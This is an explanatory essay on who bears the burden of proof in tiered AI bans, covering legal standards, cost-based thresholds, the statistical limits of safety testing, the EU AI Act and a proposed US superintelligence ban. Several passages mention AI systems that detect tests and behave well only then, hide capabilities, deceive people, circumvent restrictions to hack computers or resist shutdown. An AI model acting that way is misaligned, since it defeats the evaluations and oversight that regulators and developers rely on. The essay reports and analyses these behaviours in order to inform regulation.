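# Who must prove what in layered bans on advanced AI

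## Burdens of proof and the three tiers of an AI ban

A layered ban on advanced AI would apply stricter rules to AI systems as they become more powerful or more dangerous. The fullest proposals combine a prohibition on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), a licensing system for weaker models, and an emergency rule that stops permitted work when a sign of danger appears. No country has all three in force for AI. The proposals appear in draft treaties, bills and policy papers, which draw the lines between the tiers in different places.

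Each of these rules puts a burden of proof on someone. People who want the prohibition lifted have to show that superintelligence would be safe. A company that wants a licence has to show that its model stays within the limits, and a regulator that wants to stop a project has to show that the danger has arrived. Evidence about the safety of AI systems is often thin, and when it is, the side with the burden loses, so who carries the burden can matter as much as any test result.

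### What lawyers mean by a burden of proof

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a textbook that called "burden of proof" one of the slipperiest terms in the law, partly because it has covered two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question at all. For example, a shopper who sues over a fall on a wet floor needs some evidence, such as a photograph or a witness, or the judge will end the case before the shop has to answer. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

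The burden of persuasion can decide a close case, as it did for Brian Schaffer's parents. They thought their Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate education plan, and they wanted it to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court's account mentions no new evidence between the two rulings. The justices returned the burden to the parents because they were the side asking for relief, and remarked that very few cases end with evenly balanced evidence.

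The standard of proof is separate from the burden and sets how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts normally require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), lower courts had required a food distributor to show by clear and convincing evidence that its sales staff fell outside the overtime law. The U.S. Supreme Court left the burden on the distributor but lowered the standard to a preponderance. It explained that courts use a higher standard mainly when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship.

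If nobody proves anything, the default outcome applies, and the activity stays forbidden or stays allowed. People may not drive until they pass a test, but once they have a licence, they may keep driving until the authorities establish a reason to take it away.

A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the decision-maker treats as true once someone has shown a simpler fact, unless the other side rebuts it. For example, under the Social Security Administration's *When is a missing person presumed dead?*, the US agency presumes that a person is dead after seven years without contact, unless it can prove the person alive or explain the absence. The evidence needed to rebut a presumption varies between legal systems. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301*, which covers civil cases, the other side normally needs only enough evidence for reasonable people to conclude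 that the presumed fact is false, and the burden of persuasion does not shift. If it offers less, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved. A statute that presumed every model above a certain size to be dangerous would therefore still have to specify whether the developer must prove that its model is not dangerous or only produce enough evidence for reasonable people to reach that conclusion.

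Statistical testing has much the same structure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a test of whether a system f meets a requirement, where a function g scores the system and g(f) ≤ 0 means it complies. If the auditor starts from the null hypothesis that g(f) ≤ 0, the system is presumed compliant, and the auditor bears the burden of finding evidence strong enough to reject that hypothesis. If the auditor starts from g(f) > 0 instead, the burden falls on the company.

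The choice of null hypothesis affects behaviour as well as verdicts. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but does not specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that employers have a reason to hand over as little data as possible if compliance is presumed, and a reason to disclose if non-compliance is presumed. A test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it, so an auditor who assumes that a system complies and then finds nothing wrong has not shown that it complies.

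### The three tiers

Most proposals sort AI systems by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and inspectors can detect and count the chips that supply it. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) begin to regulate at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some set a single threshold, while others set two or three.

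The ban tier forbids superintelligence, either permanently or until someone meets stated conditions. Proof has a role only when the ban is conditional. One draft treaty in the review, by Tolga Bilge, would unconditionally prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so only a change to the treaty could allow it. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would keep their prohibition "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", so proponents of development would have to show that such mechanisms exist.

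The licensing tier allows AI development below compute and capability limits once an authority approves it. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and forbid training above that. Some designs also require applicants to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

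A tripwire is a condition, stated in advance, that halts previously permitted activity when it is met. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend comes close to having one. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, though "unacceptable" is vaguer than a tripwire should ideally be.

| Tier | Who bears the burden | What that party must show | Default if nobody shows anything |
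|---|---|---|---|
| Ban tier | Proponents of building superintelligence | That it would be safe, and whatever else the ban makes a condition of lifting it | Superintelligence stays forbidden |
| Licensing tier | The licence applicant | That the system stays within compute and capability limits; in some designs, also that it is acceptably safe | The project cannot go ahead |
| Tripwire | The regulator | That the stated danger condition has occurred | The work continues |

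In every row of the table, the burden falls on the party that wants to change something. American civil courts follow the same pattern. In Schaffer, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a treatise to the effect that a plaintiff, who generally "seeks to change the present state of affairs", should bear the risk of failing to prove the case. Whoever drafts a tier therefore largely decides who bears the burden by choosing whether the starting point is forbidden or allowed, although a statute can always depart from the pattern.

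Bills can also fall outside the table. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 proposal from two members of the US Congress, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal body is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models. A developer could not end that pause by proving anything about its own models.

### How the question entered AI policy in 2023

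In *Reframing the burden of proof*, a forum post dated 25 April, Akash (2023) objected to the view among people who test language models that testers must find evidence of danger, and that a model should be presumed safe if they find none. Akash had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy any model in which ARC Evals, an independent testing group, could find no fault. Akash argued that companies should instead have to produce evidence that their models are safe, which a government body, or one approved by the government, would review.

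Akash argued partly that losing control of AI for good would be far worse than getting its benefits some years or decades late. Akash also doubted that tests would catch every dangerous capability, especially in a model with an incentive to hide it, and expected outside auditors to have less money, expertise and access than the companies they were checking. Akash drew a comparison with drug regulation, where the manufacturer does the research and waits for approval before selling anything. Akash feared wrongful permission, or allowing a dangerous system, but critics of the US Food and Drug Administration often complain of wrongful prohibition, or forbidding something safe. An AI regime modelled on drug regulation would invite the same complaint.

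In October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, a policy paper built the same principle into a tiered regime. Scholefield and colleagues credit the paper to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, but a later copy, Miotti (2025), *Taking control*, names only Miotti. The paper proposed two thresholds for training compute. Above a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT", only a proposed international laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) could train models. The paper gave no figure for the lower danger threshold. A company working between the two thresholds would have to convince a regulator, with affirmative evidence of safety, that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Everything below the danger threshold would continue as before.

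Regulators would also hold a "kill switch". If they noticed that risks had passed an acceptable level, or that a catastrophe was imminent, they could require developers or computing providers to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would rehearse this every few months, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The same paper criticised companies' own scaling policies for presuming models safe until auditors found otherwise, but its emergency halt also depended on regulators noticing the danger.

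Much of the design was unfinished. Miotti listed things that a developer might demonstrate, such as an understanding of how its model reaches conclusions, or safeguards that would cost an attacker more than $100,000 to defeat, but conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". The paper did not state how sure regulators had to be before shutting a system down. The ban also had an exception for MAGIC, the body in charge of it, which could build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. The moratorium threshold is now dated, since Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, at about four times that level.

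*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists other proposals from 2023 and 2024 that also place the burden on AI providers, including safety cases and "regulatory markets" in which providers must buy compliance services. According to the paper, the reasoning behind all of them is that providers know more about their models than regulators do and should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance.

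That reasoning is sensible, but courts have not treated it as decisive. The parents in Schaffer made the same argument, that the school district had the information and the expertise. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that districts had a "natural advantage" but still left the burden on the parents, because the law already required schools to open their records and gave parents a right to an independent evaluation. This suggests that an AI regulator with strong rights of access might be able to meet a burden of proof that it could not meet without them, an option the 2023 proposals mostly passed over. It would work only if the access led to informative evidence, and Miotti's concession about affirmative safety is a reason to doubt that it always would.

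### Who proves, what they prove, and how convincingly

The tiers differ in who has to prove something, what they have to prove, and how convincing the proof must be. People often conflate these in debate. In the full title of the post, Akash asks that companies prove models safe, instead of auditors proving them dangerous, which changes both who must prove something and what they must prove. But either can change without the other. A government laboratory could have to certify each model as safe before it goes on the market. Or a company could have to prove only that its training run stayed under 10^24 FLOP, which is far easier than proving that the finished model will not deceive anyone.

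Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to prove models dangerous, so he wants tests persuasive enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove safety. The disagreement is smaller in a layered regime, which could use Righetti's kind of evidence for the tripwire and require affirmative evidence of safety for the licence.

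The standard of proof gets the least attention of the three. In Akash's post, developers mostly have to provide "evidence" of safety, but a footnote refers to research on what would show a model to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2023 a company could have met the weaker standard with a report of careful tests that found nothing alarming. No company could have met the stronger one, on Miotti's own account of what experts knew how to show, so a licensing tier that required it would have issued no licences.

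## How the burden decides cases the evidence leaves open

Evidence about an AI system rarely settles whether the system is dangerous. It usually supports only a probability, so the regulator has to decide how high that probability must be before it forbids the system. Since the late 1960s, some legal scholars have argued that the standard of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which here means forbidding a safe system or allowing a dangerous one.

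### A threshold based on the costs of error

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous. Forbidding the system is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of forbidding it is (1 − p) × C(wrongful prohibition). Allowing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of allowing it is p × C(wrongful permission). Forbidding is cheaper when

p × C(wrongful permission) > (1 − p) × C(wrongful prohibition),

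which rearranges to

p > C(wrongful prohibition) / [C(wrongful prohibition) + C(wrongful permission)].

For example, if forbidding a safe system does 1 unit of harm and allowing a dangerous one does 99, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this approach to papers by John Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969. *The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out Kaplan's version, which uses the same algebra with guilt in place of danger. In it, a jury weighs the harm of convicting an innocent person against the harm of acquitting a guilty one.

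Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, thinks the formula suits licences better than trials. He explains in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a ruling on past conduct matters mainly because it deters other people from some harmful acts and some harmless ones, and the best standard of proof depends on the size of those effects. A licensing decision determines whether a future act takes place, so the regulator can compare harms and benefits directly, much as a doctor does. A doctor may recommend a cheap and harmless treatment on a small chance that it will help, but will want near certainty before a dangerous operation. Similarly, a driving examiner should demand more of someone who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver. Kaplow concludes that when an act could do great harm, even a very low probability of harm can justify forbidding it.

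The right standard of proof depends only on the ratio of the harm from wrongful permission to the harm from wrongful prohibition. Kaplow points out that high stakes alone do not justify a stricter standard, because multiplying both harms by the same number doesn't change their ratio. Someone who wants a low threshold for prohibiting AI therefore has to argue that wrongful permission would be much worse than wrongful prohibition, which is a stronger claim than that AI is important.

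Kaplow subtracts the benefits of a harmful act from its harm, so permitting a dangerous system that also cured diseases would do somewhat less net harm than permitting an equally dangerous one that did nothing useful. The rule can also change what people do before they apply. For instance, companies invest less in drugs that they don't expect regulators to approve. Kaplow would include such effects in the calculation.

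### Objections to setting the standard this way

Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) is the best-known attack on mathematical methods in court. Tribe thought that advocates of these methods had greatly exaggerated their usefulness, and argued that even if the methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much with other important values for courts to use them generally. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* raise a simpler worry, that judges and jurors should try to find the truth rather than maximise utility. Both objections seem weaker for licences than for trials, because a regulator that refuses a licence does not declare anyone guilty and has to act before anyone knows the truth.

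Other critics accept probabilities but reject a fixed cut-off. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that the civil standard is a ratio comparing how probable the two sides' accounts are, and that treating it as an absolute 50% creates needless paradoxes. Some philosophers go further and deny that a high probability can ever amount to legal proof by itself. On their view, a regulator could not prove that a particular model was dangerous just by showing that most models of its type were.

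The biggest difficulty for AI is probably estimating the risk and the harm of each kind of error. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. How bad each error would be is just as contestable. A regulator who thinks wrongful permission is 9 times as bad as wrongful prohibition gets a threshold of 10%, while one who thinks it is 9,999 times as bad gets 0.01%, so the two could agree on all the test results and still make different licensing decisions.

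Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, and want regulators to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. That is reasonable if the margin covers errors in the estimate of p. But a regulator counts the same concern twice if it has already given great weight to the harm of wrongful permission and then lowers the threshold again because the outcome would be so bad.

### One test under three rules

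Suppose 2% of the AI systems of some type are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe systems. A flagged system therefore has a 160 in 650 chance of being dangerous, or about 25%. The other 9,350 systems pass, including 40 dangerous ones, so a system that passes still has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous.

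Statisticians often do this calculation with odds. A positive result is 16 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one (80% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 16. A negative result multiplies them by about 0.21 (20% divided by 95%). These multipliers are called likelihood ratios, and Kaplow (2024) restates legal decision rules in terms of them to compare conventional rules with optimal ones.

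A regulator could apply one of three rules to the result. It could require proponents to show that the risk is below 0.1%, require itself to show that danger is more likely than not, or use the 1% threshold derived from the costs above.

| Evidence | Probability of danger | Proponents must show a risk below 0.1% | Regulators must show danger more likely than not | 1% cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
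| No test yet | 2% | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Negative result | About 0.4% | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Positive result | About 25% | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

Under the first two rules, the test result doesn't change the decision. If proponents have the burden, the system stays banned even if it passes, and if regulators have the burden, it stays allowed even if it fails. This is because all three probabilities in the table fall between 0.1% and 50%, a range that leaves the default outcome in place. The result changes the decision only under the rule that sets a 1% threshold.

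If a wrongful ban counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful permission as a loss of 99, ignoring the test would more than double the total loss. Banning all 10,000 systems would mean 9,800 wrongful bans, for a loss of 9,800. Allowing them all would mean 200 wrongful permissions, for a loss of 19,800. The 1% threshold would wrongly ban 490 systems and wrongly allow 40, for a loss of 4,450.

The first two rules are right under other assumptions about how bad each error is. A 0.1% limit is correct if wrongful permission is 999 times as bad as wrongful prohibition, and 50% is correct if they are equally bad. A legislature that writes either standard into law therefore takes a position on how the two errors compare, whether or not it has discussed the question.

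The outcome also depends heavily on the starting probability. If 20% of systems were dangerous instead of 2%, a positive result would raise the probability to 80%, enough for the regulators to meet their burden, and a negative one would lower it only to 5%, still above the 1% threshold. Many lawyers are uneasy about using base rates like this. Kaplow argues that their unease should not influence the rules for future conduct, since a doctor who ignored how common a disease was would misread the tests for it. But doctors can count past patients, and there are no past superintelligences to count, so a figure such as 2% would have to come from judgement, and proponents and regulators would presumably argue about it.

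A second test of the same quality could settle the case if it were independent of the first. Two negative results would bring the probability down to about 0.09%, and proponents would meet their burden. Two positive results would raise it to about 84%, and regulators would meet theirs. The second test would help less if it were not independent. A dangerous system that passed the first test because it recognised that it was being tested would probably pass the second as well.

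### Why showing safety takes more evidence than showing danger

One failure that testers can reproduce is enough to prove a danger, such as a model's ability to produce working instructions for a weapon. But no number of refusals can prove that the model would never produce such instructions, because a series of clean trials can only put an upper limit on how often it fails.

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability r. It then has a (1 − r)^n chance of passing n independent trials in a row. The upper limit on r, with 95% confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded their fellow surgeons of this rule at a time when many were reporting operations with no deaths or complications,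 and gave it as valid for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can therefore say only that the risk is probably below 3%.

The number of trials needed rises quickly as the limit on the failure rate falls. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 299 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to show one below 1 in 1,000. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one of those trials fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim. Even at 1 failure in 10,000, a widely used model that answered a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

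This limit on the failure rate is different from the probability p in the cost formula. After 30,000 clean trials, the true rate could be zero or close to 1 in 10,000, and the trials alone do not show how likely each possibility is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using 95% upper limits to be cautious may backfire when those limits are used in later decisions. It recommends using the whole range of possible rates, weighted by probability. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. A regulator therefore should not use 3/n in the formula as if it were p.

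A clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the two for a 520-prompt test of whether a model's rate of harmful answers is a given figure or half that figure. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as exactly one harmful answer. A model with the higher rate would give about five harmful answers on average, so a single one favours the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.01% and 0.005%, one harmful answer carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean record. A single failure therefore outweighs a clean record most when failures are rare, as with the rare catastrophes that advocates of a ban on superintelligence worry about most.

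Kaur also uses the cost formula to work out how much testing a regulator should require. A regulator that considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, would need 915 clean trials to decide between a harm rate of 1% and half that rate. For a harm rate of 0.1% it would need 9,204 trials, and for 0.01% it would need 92,097. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

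### Why AI tests fall short of the 3/n rule

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations the system will face in use. AI tests often violate both assumptions.

Test designers typically write a few templates and produce many variations on each. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the next too, so the second refusal adds little information. Kaur estimates how much information is lost with a standard correction from survey statistics. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, every 3.4 prompts carry about as much information as one independent prompt. A test of 30,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, and would rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 2,900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

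The prompts may also differ from what users type. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts might still be close to what attackers write. More generally, a model could pass every prompt in a test and still fail on most of the requests it later receives, if the test barely covers requests of that kind. A clean test record therefore supports no conclusion about real use unless someone also shows that the test prompts resemble real requests.

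A model that can detect when it is being tested violates both assumptions. If its policy is to behave well whenever it detects a test, thousands of clean trials may all result from that one policy, and they provide little evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Surgical trials do not have this problem, because a patient's arteries do not behave differently during a trial.

Better tests can reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur shows that a trial's value depends on how differently dangerous and acceptable systems perform. In one hypothetical example, an expert who keeps adjusting the attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that expert would be as informative as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts used to determine whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But the whole attempt counts as one trial, even if it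 includes a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer. The tester also needs to know the 90% figure, which means trying the same attack on a model known to be dangerous. If the new model is better at spotting tests than that one, the figure will be too high.

### What software engineers concluded

Engineers met the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

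Another method is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program in an earlier experiment, the trend suggested that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

A third option was redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each answer, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. When joint failures are very rare, testing cannot reveal this dependence. Versions that failed together once in ten million hours could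 easily run for a century without doing so, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that for such reliable systems, experiments could disprove an assumption like independence but never prove it.

The same caution applies to AI developers who rely on several safeguards. *R-BED* gives the example of two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the safeguards fail together 2% of the time, but if nobody has shown independence, the true figure could be anything from 0% to 10%.

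*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion about the limits of testing. It described three options for software that nobody could show to be as safe as required. Society could use it with limited confidence, not use it, or accept a less demanding requirement as an openly political choice about risk. In an AI regime, the default outcome would determine which of the first two applied.

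In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and thought its basic message still held. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, cheaper computers had made far longer tests possible, but longer tests raised other doubts, such as whether the testing equipment worked and could reliably recognise a wrong answer. The same doubt applies to AI, where it may be hard to judge 30,000 answers correctly even though running 30,000 prompts is easy.

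The chance that a safety argument is wrong can also matter more than the risk it estimates. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a 1-in-100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong.

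Safety cases for AI are open to the same doubt. Suppose that proponents of a superintelligent system argue that its risk is 0.01%, but the regulator sees a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, so the proponents fail to meet a limit of 0.1%. Strigini suggests that a backup argument can help. If the proponents could also show that the risk would be at most 1% even if their main argument failed, the overall risk would fall to about 0.06%, which is within the limit.

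Strigini also expects doubt to shrink as a system runs without surprises under strict monitoring. New airliners can build up that record in service, but a ban on superintelligence would prevent anyone from doing the same, so those who want to build it would have to make their case without such a record.

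## Deciding which tier a system belongs to

Someone has to decide which tier an AI system is in before that tier's test can be applied. The evidence for that decision can be as weak as the evidence about danger, so classification has its own burden of proof. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model is superintelligent at 30%, and the law requires whoever bears the burden to show at least a 75% probability. If the regulator must show that the model is superintelligent, the regulator fails, and the developer can apply for a licence. If the developer must show that it is not, the developer also fails, because 70% is not enough, and the model falls under the ban. If the ban is permanent, the developer never gets to present evidence of safety.

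Under a standard of more likely than not, the burden of proof would rarely decide the tier, since one side or the other would meet the standard unless the chance was exactly 50%. With a 75% standard, the burden decides the tier whenever the chance is between 25% and 75%, and with a 95% standard, whenever it is between 5% and 95%.

Lawmakers have three main ways to separate the tiers. They can use a measurable proxy, such as training compute. They can list the capabilities that put a system in a stricter tier. Or they can define a tier by an outcome, such as the disempowerment of humanity.

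| Method | Example | When evidence becomes available | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured proxy | More than 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act | Before training starts, from the developer's plans | Whether the model is as capable as its size suggests |
| Capability list | Six "precursor" characteristics in a US bill | Once there is a model to test | How much of a capability counts, and whether tests missed one |
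| Outcome | A system able to disempower humanity | Perhaps only when the outcome happens | Whether the system could really do it |

### Training compute and the EU's presumption

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP.

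Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well ahead, so the notice can come before training ends. With the notice, the company may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the company fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments, and the model stays in the stricter category.

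This presumption is stronger than the one in Idaho's civil courts because it shifts both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion to the company. The Act does not specify how convincing "sufficiently substantiated" arguments must be. The Commission also enforces the rules for these models, so the company has to persuade its own regulator, although it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

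A company that loses the dispute over classification can continue its work, but it must test its model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can restrict the model later under separate powers. Because a wrong classification leads to some extra paperwork and testing rather than the end of the project, it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the company. The same presumption would be much harsher if it led to a ban.

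The Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The burden could therefore start with the Commission for a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and with the company for an equally capable model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

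The presumption can miss capable models. DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest models of early 2025, but Scher and colleagues estimate that its training compute was less than half the EU threshold. The presumption can also catch weak models, and probably will more often over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, while the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models. A growing share of the models above the threshold will then be far less capable than the best ones, and rebuttals, which the Act treats as exceptional, could become routine. The Commission can amend the threshold to prevent this.

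### The capability list in the US bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, uses all three methods. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system that can plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Both kinds would be permanently illegal.

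The bill defines the next tier down by compute. Its sponsors' summary defines "advanced AI" as systems trained on 10^25 operations or more. Work on these would stop at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and would need final approval before releasing a system to the public. The threshold is nearly the same as the EU's, but crossing it would halt a project instead of adding to the developer's duties. It is also a definition rather than a presumption, so on the summary's wording a developer could not escape the pause by showing that its model was weak.

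The capability list sits between these two tiers. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these characteristics, even for a company's internal use.

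The words "could lead to" matter because it is much easier to prove that a trait could lead to superintelligence than that it will, even if the standard of proof is the same. If Congress has already listed deception as such a trait, a developer's argument that deception in a small chatbot could never lead to superintelligence would presumably be irrelevant, and the only question left would be whether the chatbot deceives people.

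Long lists also make it harder to prove that a system belongs outside the tier. The government would need to find only one trait, while a developer who had to clear a system would need to rule out all six. Suppose each of six tests wrongly flags 5% of systems that lack its trait, and the errors are independent. A system with none of the traits would still be flagged by at least one test about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95^6). To bring that down to 5%, each test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.85%. A regulator could instead retest the flagged systems, but this would help only if the retest did not repeat the first test's mistakes.

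### Whether the list already covers models in use

Schlangen's main objection is that AI companies already have models with these traits. In the press release announcing the bill, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw what the leading companies are building now.

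A press release does not settle how a court would read a statute, and a court could read "automate" more narrowly. A model that writes code and runs experiments automates parts of AI research, but one that could design its successor without human help would automate the whole process. The bill's sponsors could say they meant the second kind. That would still leave the question of what "greatly accelerate" means. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether a doubling is "great".

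The objection looks stronger for deception, which the list includes without a qualifying adverb. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* mentions disclosures by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute about unprompted behaviour, including a case in which an AI tool used deception to reach its objective. If one such case is enough to show that a model "displays" the characteristic, nearly all advanced models would qualify. If the bill means a stable ability to mislead people about important matters, fewer would qualify, but testers would have to agree on what counts as stable and important.

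If nearly every advanced model has at least one precursor, the list would undo the bill's licensing tier. The department could write its rules and accept applications, but the models that companies wanted to build would already be illegal. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The pause has a lower limit of 10^25 operations, but the precursor rule, as Schlangen describes it, applies to systems of any size.

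Sanders and Casar draw the line early. Casar has said that development must stop before there are machines that people cannot shut down, the newsletter Narativ reports. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late if the system could resist it. Sanders pointed to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack in July 2026, and OpenAI needed at least a week to work out that its own product was responsible. A company that takes that long to recognise what its model did could also be slow to recognise how capable the model has become.

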